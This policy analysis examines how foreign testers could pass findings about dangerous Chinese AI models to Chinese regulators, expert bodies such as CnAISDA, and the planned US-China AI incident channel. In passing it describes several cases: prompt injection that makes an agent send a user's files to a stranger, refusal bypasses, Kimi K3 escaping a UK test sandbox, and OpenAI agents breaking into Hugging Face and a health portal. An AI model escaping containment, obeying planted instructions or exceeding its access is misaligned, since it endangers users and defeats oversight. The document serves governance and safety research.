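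Neither view binds a Chinese official. The 2021 rules apply to flaws in network products, including software, and their duties assume a defect that the provider can repair and then describe to users. On that basis, four kinds of finding would probably fare differently:

- **Code supplied with a model runs an attacker's commands when someone loads it.** This is an ordinary software flaw, and the developer must report it.
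- **An AI agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page and sends its user's files to a stranger.** An attacker has turned the product against its user, so the case for reporting is fairly strong.
- **A user words a request so that a chatbot drops its refusals.** The user has defeated a control, but the product and its data may be perfectly secure. The developer could argue either way.
- **A model writes working attack code on request.** Nobody has broken into the product, and the victim is someone else. The rules fit badly.

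The last two cover most of what foreign government institutes report about Chinese models. A developer that received such a finding could reasonably decide that it had no vulnerability to report to MIIT, though the separate duty to report illegal output to the CAC might still apply.

### What the alerts on AI agents covered

The clearest sign of how these bodies deal with AI is their response to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that Chinese users rushed to install in early 2026. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, is Austrian (Lisboeta News, *China warns of security risks from popular AI agent OpenClaw*, 2026). By early April, every body in the table, or its parent ministry, had issued a warning about OpenClaw.

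MIIT's database had published a security warning about OpenClaw by 5 February, when Reuters reported it. On 10 March CNCERT called the agent's default security settings "extremely fragile", according to Jiang's *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (2026). Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026) described the danger as attackers taking over entire systems through badly configured installations. On 11 March MIIT's database added a list of six things to do and six to avoid, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). Its recommendations included limiting exposure to the internet and giving the agent as few permissions as possible.

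The information centre under the Ministry of Public Security issued its warning about the AI agent OpenClaw on 13 March (Zhao, 2026, *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*). The Ministry of State Security advised users to run the agent in isolation. On 22 March, CNCERT and an industry association published guidelines that also addressed cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). On 2 April, CNNVD reported a surge in AI-related vulnerabilities (Trivium China, 2026, *China’s vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws*).

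These bodies can evidently act fast on an AI product, and their alerts can reach readers abroad. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) relayed CNCERT's warning to readers in Thailand within a week. But OpenClaw is a foreign product, and the alerts told users how to protect themselves from its weak settings and excessive permissions, which is close to the bodies' ordinary work. The alerts did not accuse a Chinese company of releasing a model that could harm other people, and nothing in these accounts suggests that a foreign report prompted them.

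### Incident reports and the national emergency plan

If someone has already suffered harm, a different set of rules may apply. The CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025, require organisations that run networks in China, or provide services through them, to report incidents above a certain size. A leak of more than a million people's personal data or a direct loss of more than five million yuan reaches the threshold. Operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour, while ordinary companies have four hours to tell the CAC's provincial office. The CAC opened a hotline and online forms for these reports, and it encourages the public to report serious incidents too.

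The measures define an incident by the damage to a network, its data or the services that run on it, so a laboratory result is not an incident. When Kimi K3 broke out of its test environment at UK AISI, the network belonged to a British institute, so no operator in China had anything to report. The measures would cover the attacks with DeepSeek's model that CrowdStrike described only where a victim ran a network in China. Even then, only the victim would have to report, not the model's developer.

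The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, published the National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025. It lists AI security incidents among the emergencies for which the state should prepare. An official who wanted to act on a foreign warning could cite the plan to show that the matter deserved attention. But the plan covers emergency response in general and does not require developers to report what their models can do.

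### How DeepSeek responded to outsiders in 2025

Three cases from early 2025 show how one Chinese developer behaved when foreigners contacted it directly. All three concerned the handling of data.

Wiz, a cloud security company, announced on 29 January 2025 that it had found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could access without a password. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys, and an intruder could have taken full control of it. The researchers were unsure how to report the problem, so they wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile they could find. DeepSeek closed the database within an hour, apparently without replying. The 2021 rules requiring Chinese companies to keep a clear channel for such reports had been in force for more than three years.

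Wiz's account mentions no Chinese authority, and DeepSeek may have had no duty to inform one. Duan and Xie distinguish between a company that supplies a product and one that operates a network. The operator must verify and repair a flaw, but they list reporting it to MIIT within two days only among the supplier's duties. An unprotected database on DeepSeek's own servers seems to fall under the operator's duties. A foreign finder's report of even a textbook security failure to a Chinese developer may therefore never reach the authorities.

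South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission wrote to DeepSeek on 31 January to ask how it used personal data. DeepSeek appointed a local representative on 10 February and admitted four days later that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. It suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on 15 February. In April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. It said the data included the text of prompts, which went to Volcano Engine, a ByteDance cloud business. DeepSeek had stopped sending the prompts on 10 April, and the commission told it to delete those already sent. The app returned to Korean stores on 28 April with a revised privacy policy.

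The commission obtained these changes from the company itself. In February, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said publicly that Beijing would never ask a company to collect or store data illegally. The spokesperson was defending the government's conduct and gave no sign that a Chinese regulator was checking the Korean concerns.

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, got a much worse response. On 28 January it asked the two companies behind DeepSeek what data they collected, from which sources and for what purpose, and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The Garante dealt with the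 companies directly, without going through a Chinese authority.

DeepSeek responded quickly when the fault was obvious and easy to fix. It cooperated with South Korea, where it wanted its app back in the stores, but denied Italy's jurisdiction in the same two weeks. How difficult the remedy was for DeepSeek probably explains this pattern better than the finder's legal standing, since Wiz had no power over the company and got the fastest result.

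A finding about a dangerous capability would usually be harder for the developer to confirm and fix than an exposed database. DeepSeek could confirm Wiz's report by checking the database, and fix the problem by restricting access to it. To confirm that a model can attack a company network, the developer might have to rebuild the foreign test. Fixing the problem might then require retraining the model, which would lose some of its ordinary coding ability. The developer could also dispute whether the result mattered, which would be hard to do with a million exposed log lines. The Korean and Italian authorities could also put pressure on DeepSeek because they controlled access to the app, but authorities have no such control over published weights.

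## The China AI Safety and Development Association and expert networks

A foreign tester who gets no useful answer from a developer could turn to Chinese AI scientists, some of whom advise their government and have worked with foreign colleagues for years. Since February 2025, several of the best known have belonged to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Foreigners can contact it easily, but it has no known legal power over any Chinese company.

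### Why China formed an association

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the most detailed study of CnAISDA. It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents, and traces the idea for the association to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British and US governments announced the first two AI safety institutes there, and some leading Chinese experts wanted China to have one too. In June 2024 Chinese speakers at an AI conference publicly supported the idea, and over the following months several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be bidding to become the official institute.

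Sheehan adds a diplomatic reason. The US government was preparing to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, and foreign contacts told the Chinese side that it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation. Chinese agencies debated the matter through the late summer and autumn and, Sheehan heard, competed to own the new body, but they were too late for the meeting. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project, lists ten founding members of the network without China, although individual Chinese experts joined some sessions.

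CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The public policy scholar Xue Lan, who chaired the event, said the association would represent China in dialogue and collaboration with foreign institutes, according to *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. A document shared at the event made six proposals, including early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic risks and ways to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. None of the proposals explains how one country's testers would report a dangerous model to another country.

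### A network of existing institutions

The association has eight founding members. Tsinghua University is the hub and provides the contact address and telephone number. The others are Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two organisations under MIIT, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The China Center had little previous connection to AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide support services or speak for industrial development.

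According to one analysis, a network suited the government because it did not have to choose a winner among rival institutes, kept its options open on regulation, and gained a voice in international talks without placing new safety requirements on Chinese developers. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations. The drawback is limited capacity. In mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, whereas the UK institute started with a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English.

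The association's standing therefore depends on the people in it. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Xi Jinping has praised his work in a public letter. Xue Lan is an external adviser to the State Council and chaired a science ministry advisory body that called in 2021 for AI to always remain under human control. Zeng Yi, of the Institute of Automation, sits on a national committee for AI governance. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a municipal body that is not one of the association's eight members but seems to test Chinese models.

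Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who heads Tsinghua CISS, does not appear on the association's website but has been its main public advocate. In a newspaper article about the launch, she defended open-source models, accepting that they may be easier to misuse but arguing that their transparency helps people detect problems. A foreign tester who finds a danger in a model's published weights could present the finding to her as an example of this benefit.

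### How close it is to the government

CnAISDA's leaders said from the start that it had government support. Singer and colleagues found this credible but could not establish the exact relationship, and in June 2025 they named the NDRC only as a possible sponsor. Later that year, the same three researchers reported in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers) that an NDRC official had publicly confirmed government backing. In 2026, Sheehan wrote that people had told him and others that the association was under the NDRC, though not formally part of the government.

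These accounts are compatible, and the later ones are more definite, but the evidence is still thin. An official can back an organisation without supervising it, Sheehan's information is second-hand, and neither he nor the AI Frontiers article cites a charter or founding order. Being "under" the NDRC might mean that the commission gives CnAISDA instructions, or only that the commission is its official sponsor. A tester can reasonably expect someone at CnAISDA to know whom to call at the NDRC, but a report sent to one may not reach the other.

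### What it could do with a finding

CnAISDA can receive a foreign finding. Its stated purpose is to deal with foreign institutes, it has a known address, and its leading figures regularly speak to foreigners. However, it has published no procedure for receiving confidential test results, so a tester would probably write to an individual.

Some of the association's members can check a finding, and the strongest candidate is the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), a set of observations from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Paul Triolo describes it as perhaps the country's most technically capable institution for evaluating advanced models. The laboratory trains large models and runs OpenCompass, a system that covers hundreds of benchmarks. In July 2025, it published an analysis of extreme risks from Chinese and foreign models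 with the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, and AI Frontiers noted that the laboratory had used Inspect, the UK institute's evaluation software. It could therefore probably rerun a foreign tester's Inspect test without rebuilding it. The main drawback is a conflict of interest, because the laboratory would be judging a competitor's model.

CAICT has more routine contact with companies. In July 2025 it published detailed safety assessments of 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) in the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. It would therefore have some relevant experience if a foreign institute reported a model for producing attack code.

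However, most of the results that CAICT reports are anonymous, and it relies on companies to volunteer for its tests, so it has reason to keep on good terms with them. It might be willing to repeat a foreign test in private but reluctant to confirm in public that a named Chinese model is dangerous.

As far as the available accounts show, CnAISDA cannot issue orders. Sheehan considers it unclear whether the association has any power beyond that of its members, and the members' powers are limited. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to a company's unreleased model, or that its results automatically affect regulatory approval. CAICT belongs to a ministry, but the ministry itself would have to take any action.

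The association can try to persuade developers. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 through an industry alliance linked to CAICT. The signatories other than DeepSeek restated the commitments under CnAISDA's name in July 2025. AI Frontiers also reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed similar international commitments around the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them. Because the commitments are voluntary, a developer facing a costly retraining could ignore CnAISDA without breaking any rule, and the weights might already be public by the time a ministry stepped in.

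### From the association to an authority

For a finding to have legal effect, someone in the network would have to take it to a ministry or regulator. Sources document a number of connections to such bodies, but it is an inference that any of these connections could be used to pass on a foreign test result.

| Destination | Documented connection | Inferred step |
|---|---|---|
| State Council | Xue Lan advises it from outside | He raises the finding, and officials ask a ministry to act |
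| NDRC | An official confirmed government backing; Sheehan heard that CnAISDA is under the commission | CnAISDA passes on reports, and the NDRC calls in the CAC |
| MIIT | CAICT and one other member are subordinate to it | CAICT reports a foreign result that it has repeated |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Xue Lan has chaired one of its advisory bodies | Advisers use the finding to explain a new risk |
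| CAC | Two members sit on a committee with CNCERT; Zeng Yi co-chairs a committee of a CAC-hosted conference | CNCERT or the conference's organisers alert the regulator |

The last row matters most because the CAC can order a developer to correct a service. A national cybersecurity association set up the committee with CNCERT, which covers AI security governance, in October 2023 at the initiative of Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and others. Gao reported in *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee* that BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were among the founding members. But the group had 58 founding organisations, some of them AI companies, so it would be a poor place to discuss an undisclosed danger in one company's model.

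The connection to the World Internet Conference is more promising for a foreigner. The CAC, the regulator that could act on a finding, hosts the conference, which has a specialised committee on AI. Zeng Yi chaired the committee's symposium on the safety risks of advanced AI in Beijing in March 2026, where more than 50 experts from around the world discussed a planned report, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). The conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge among the leads of the programme behind the report. The programme produces reports and meetings, though, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's position gives him no say in how the CAC treats a company.

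MIIT is the easiest ministry to reach through the association's members. CAICT's president and a deputy head of the ministry's science and technology department both attended the AI industry alliance's plenary meeting in February 2026, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). CAICT could raise a finding with officials it already meets. MIIT would then have to persuade the CAC, unless the finding also counted as a software vulnerability.

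The experts may have more influence on general policy than on single cases. In April 2025 the Communist Party's Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues read such statements as a sign that the CnAISDA group may be shaping the leadership's thinking. Xi used similar language in Shanghai in July 2026 and also spoke of preventing loss of control, as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on extinction risk from AI. Other advisers and events, such as the year's cyber incidents, could explain these statements equally well. Even if the experts did shape them, that took many months, and a tester with a finding about an unreleased model may have only a few weeks.

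### What changed in 2026

CnAISDA described itself in more technical terms in 2026. In Paris it had spoken mainly of representing China. On 18 July 2026 it organised a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on evaluation, standards and cooperation. The Tsinghua institute's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) states that the association will continue to advance research on safety evaluation and promote safety standards.

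More than 70 people attended, including delegates from the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated evaluation and said that reproducible tests build trust. Participants also discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards, which would let a Chinese institute accept a foreign result without repeating the whole test. The account records no agreement on this. The speakers presented work by Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory, not by any CnAISDA staff. The association had become more active in convening meetings but still showed no sign of having its own powers.

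Observers at the same conference disagreed about the wider climate for AI safety in China. Triolo thought that Xi's remarks on safety were groundbreaking and that China's safety institutes had become serious counterparts for foreign ones. His co-author Alvin Wang Graylin heard from contacts close to the regulators that "safety" in practice still meant security and control of information. He expected proposals about loss of control to get little support, and saw better prospects for joint work against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. The disagreement may partly reflect whom each man met, since Triolo concentrated on the safety institutes. Their accounts suggest that experts would take a finding about sandbox escape more seriously than regulators would, and that both groups might listen to a finding about attack code.

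### The international network of testing bodies

China formed CnAISDA partly to join the network of government institutes now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but was still outside it in 2026. The network changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to a UK government press release. When it met in Seoul in July 2026, it had the same ten members as at its founding: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists them.

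Chinese membership in the network would be of limited help because the network works on methods, such as how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities and keep logs. It completed its first guidance document around the time of the Seoul meeting. Chinese institutes can use the methods that members publish without joining, and a shared method would make a foreign result easier to repeat. UK AISI does not describe the network as a system for sending warnings about particular models, so a Chinese member would not automatically receive one.

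The network's members have also discussed what testers should withhold. Canada's institute argued that testers should be as transparent as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withhold datasets on weapons and cyberattacks and details of techniques for defeating safeguards. A Chinese institute would need this material to repeat the most serious tests. French researchers in the same series advised testers to decide at the outset whose decision a test should inform. If a Chinese regulator will make that decision, it would make sense to prepare a version of the evidence that testers can safely send to China.

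US testers also face a legal complication. In March 2025 the US government placed BAAI on the Entity List, which bars organisations under US jurisdiction from transferring technology to it. The listing does not forbid ordinary conversation, but its exact boundaries are unclear for a technical subject such as AI, according to AI Frontiers. An American institute might be able to describe a finding to BAAI but hesitate to send the test software. It would have fewer concerns with a member that is not on the list.

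China has also backed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, none of them a major Western democracy. Graylin describes its work as infrastructure and training for developing countries. For now, it is of little use to government testers in London or Washington.

### Track II meetings

Experts also meet in Track II talks, in which participants do not speak for their governments. The best known on AI safety are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists, mainly from China and Western countries. Yao is one of the main conveners, and BAAI has been closely involved. According to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study by the think tank IAPS, the first three dialogues each led to a joint statement that expressed strong concern about AI risks and called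 for international cooperation. Xue Lan signed two of them. Tsinghua CISS has held long-running talks on AI and national security with American think tanks.

These meetings would let a scientist from a foreign institute explain a test result to Yao or Xue in person, answer doubts about the method and ask who in Beijing should see it. MIRI records that Xue and Zeng also joined a public panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, where Xue called existing agreements on AI fragmented. But the meetings are not scheduled around test results, and the joint statements deal with principles instead of particular models. A Chinese participant who relays an accusation against a national champion also takes a professional risk that a foreign colleague does not share.

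### What has passed along these routes

Foreign safety practices and tools have reached China through expert networks. The 2024 industry commitments closely followed the international ones made in Seoul. The Shanghai laboratory adopted British test software, and Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Singer and colleagues see such borrowing as the main strength of these contacts, because Chinese institutions adopt foreign ideas most readily when those ideas also serve China's interests.

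None of these sources describes a foreign test result on a named Chinese model that passed through CnAISDA, a member institute or a Track II meeting to an authority that then acted. The closest cases are domestic. CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 together and found sensitive content in 6% of its reasoning processes. Researchers at Peking University, a CnAISDA member, discovered that a short prompt could make R1 reason endlessly, and a Chinese cybersecurity platform covered the flaw. According to ChinAI, both results appear in a CAICT report of November 2025, which shows that a ministry's institute collects and publishes findings about a leading developer. ChinAI does not say whether MIIT or the CAC acted on either result.

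Experts might have passed on foreign results in closed meetings, which leave few records. A private warning might work better than a public one, because the developer and the ministry could fix the problem without embarrassment. But the foreign institute would struggle to find out whether the warning had arrived.

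## Government talks from Geneva in 2024 to the incident channel of 2026

Foreign governments, unlike universities and companies, can raise a finding with the Chinese government in official talks. China and the United States first held such talks on AI in May 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a standing dialogue and a separate line for AI incidents. The United Kingdom has its own AI dialogue with China. Ministers can discuss any subject in a dialogue, but the incident line has a narrower purpose, and a dangerous laboratory result may not count as an incident.

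### Geneva, May 2024

The first talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included CAC officials.

According to the American readout, the two sides exchanged views on AI safety and risk management, and the US delegation raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. According to the Chinese readout, China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as "setting up the table" and finds no substantive agreement in the public record.

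Participants later recalled that Chinese officials treated worries about loss of control as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Their memories of the closed meeting may be selective, but the Chinese readout supports what they said about export controls. If an American official had presented a test result on a Chinese model in Geneva, the Chinese side would probably have responded by complaining about chip restrictions.

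The first half may no longer hold, because in 2026 the CAC itself named loss of control as a risk of AI agents. Its officials would find it harder to dismiss a finding about sandbox escape as theoretical. The complaint about chips is still current, since the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips again on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

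The Geneva talks had no early follow-up. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, written in September 2026, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on the subject. The main agreement in that period came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment.

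### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Two days before Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had begun discussing a channel on AI with China. The newspaper called this a dramatic reversal and attributed it to alarm about recent technological leaps.

The two governments described the outcome differently. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced that the presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, and spoke broadly of promoting development and improving governance (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). American officials described a narrower aim. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and expected discussions to start within four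 to eight weeks. His remarks appear in Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

Such a protocol would have directly concerned Chinese open-weight models, because anyone, including non-state actors, can download published weights. Foreign findings about what these models can do would then have been evidence in the negotiation. But neither China's list of outcomes from September nor the White House's wording on the AI dialogue includes the protocol.

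Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks in New York on 20 September, about four months after the Beijing summit and later than Bessent had expected. According to Domino Theory, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, on the sidelines of a G20 meeting in North Carolina shortly before the talks, and Bessent had held limited exchanges on AI with Chinese counterparts at another G20 meeting.

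Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. According to China's readout, as summarised in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse and abuse of AI. Misuse is the official theme closest to a foreign finding about attack code. Trump seemed less interested in new restrictions. Before the summit, he wrote that super intelligence, his name for AI, would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (AFP, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

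### The American and Chinese texts

The White House announced the results on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese version a day later in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' sentences on AI.

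| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agree on their establishment |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident line | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

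The sentences are so similar that officials probably drafted them together. The most visible difference is the term for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", whereas the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Taken literally, "super intelligence" would exclude most of the Chinese models that foreigners test, since few people would call them superhuman. But American officials use the term as a synonym for AI, so the difference probably matters little unless one side wants a reason to refuse a message.

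The gaps common to both governments' wording on AI matter more than the differences. Neither version defines an incident, names an office, or mentions testing or test results. In both, the governments have only agreed to establish the incident line.

The two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The Chinese list puts this agreement after its eight numbered items, separate from the item on AI. The AI line therefore seems to be a civilian project, although neither government has said so.

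### What happened in November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the plans in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also said the countries were setting up a direct channel to notify each other quickly of a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary did not list these topics.

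A week after the speech, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for the November exchange. Public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel, what kind of incident would trigger it, or what either side should do after an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump told reporters that both men thought at least minimal safeguards were a good thing. When a reporter asked what minimal safeguards would mean, Trump said he and Xi had not discussed definitions (the Czech news site iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem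 hovořil*).

It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The governments may regard the presidents' own conversation as the exchange, since experts had expected it around or during the summit. But *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, mentions no separate session of officials, only a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI, which it attributes to the Chinese readout. The United States had not published its own account when the report appeared. The two presidents also created a Board of Trade in the same series of summits, and China's commerce ministry announced that the board had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The AI dialogue has no comparable public record of a first working session.

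Bessent reported the one specific result in a television interview on 20 November, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). However, VOA found that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments had published it, so either could later hold the other to the text.

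In the same interview Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers were using them. He concluded that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue, but he did not say that he had raised any of these models with He Lifeng.

On this evidence, the incident channel was still a plan at the end of November 2026. Nobody had publicly named its staff, set its threshold or reported that it was operating.

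### Does a laboratory finding count as an incident?

As Bessent described it, the channel is a poor fit for most foreign danger findings. As EconoTimes paraphrased him, each government would notify the other of a serious incident involving "its" models, which most naturally means the notifying government's own. If an American agent got loose and reached Chinese networks, Washington would call Beijing. With a foreign danger finding, the country that tested the model tells the country that built it.

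Recent events help explain this design. The best-known incidents of 2026 involved American systems, including the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and one that entered an Australian government health portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, worried that if such an agent reached sensitive infrastructure in China or the United States, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that this was not an attack. A line for that purpose has to carry a quick message from the side that caused the problem, whereas a laboratory finding comes from an uninvolved party and needs a slow technical discussion.

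Other experts told VOA what might trigger use of the channel. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson divided incidents into deliberate attacks using AI and accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research. Her second group comes closest to covering test results, since a model that escapes from a sealed test environment has behaved unexpectedly during research. But she presumably meant developers' research on their own models, not tests by outsiders.

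Elmgren and Koh propose the most exact definition of an incident: a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property, and which requires an urgent, large-scale response. Most laboratory results would not meet this definition, because the test has endangered nobody and the right response is usually for one developer to fix one model.

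The table shows how these texts apply to four kinds of finding about a Chinese model. These judgments are inferences because the governments have not published a definition.

| Finding | Incident channel, as Bessent described it | Elmgren and Koh's definition |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes working attack code in a test | Outside | Outside, because nobody is in danger yet |
| Testers get past the model's refusals | Outside | Outside, for the same reason |
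| The model breaks out of a foreign test environment | Probably outside | Outside, unless it reaches real systems and causes an emergency |
| Criminals use the model to shut down hospitals | Unclear, because the model is Chinese but the caller may be American | Inside |

The hacking with DeepSeek's model that CrowdStrike reported would fit best in the last row, but a report of it might still fail. Elmgren and Koh would use other mechanisms for clearly hostile incidents that someone has attributed to a state, and they do not want the channel to become a place for attribution. If the American side believed that the hackers worked for a government, it could not use the channel as Elmgren and Koh designed it.

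An official could still mention a laboratory result on the line, but the definition determines whether anyone at the other end has instructions to write it down, find an expert and reply. Without such instructions, what happens to the message depends on one official's goodwill.

The dialogue suits a laboratory finding better, because both texts let it cover AI risks in general. The exchange on testing that Bessent wanted could also familiarize Chinese officials with American methods before they see an American result. Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. That would cover a test's design but perhaps not its results, since the prompts and logs that prove a dangerous capability are often sensitive. The dialogue is also slow. Four months passed between the Beijing summit and the New York talks, long enough for a developer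 to publish a model's weights.

### The proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

Elmgren, who also co-wrote the main study of CnAISDA, published the proposal with Koh soon after the Beijing summit and called its recommendations provisional. They wanted a small, formal channel for AI incidents between the two countries alone, because more parties would bring higher coordination costs and competing agendas. Participation would be voluntary and create no enforceable duties. The subjects would be shared risks:

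- misuse by non-state actors;
- malfunctions and loss of control;
- theft of models by third parties;
- unintended effects across borders.

They excluded intelligence exchange and broader disputes about AI governance, as well as slow problems such as a model's gradual decline in performance.

The proposal has three tiers that set when the two sides use the channel and how it works in each case. It draws on distinctions from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. Most foreign danger findings would fall under information sharing. The proposal also includes regular exchanges outside emergencies, mainly to keep the emergency channel working and the people at each end in practice. Those exchanges would probably be the best opportunity to raise a laboratory finding.

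They suggest the State Department for the American end, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. The State Department already runs the American half of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control messages with Russia, and CAISI has testing agreements with the main US developers. For the Chinese end, they suggest the foreign ministry working with the CAC, or the CAC as lead host if a quick link to technical experts matters most. They say the CAC should act as a state body rather than in its parallel role as a party office.

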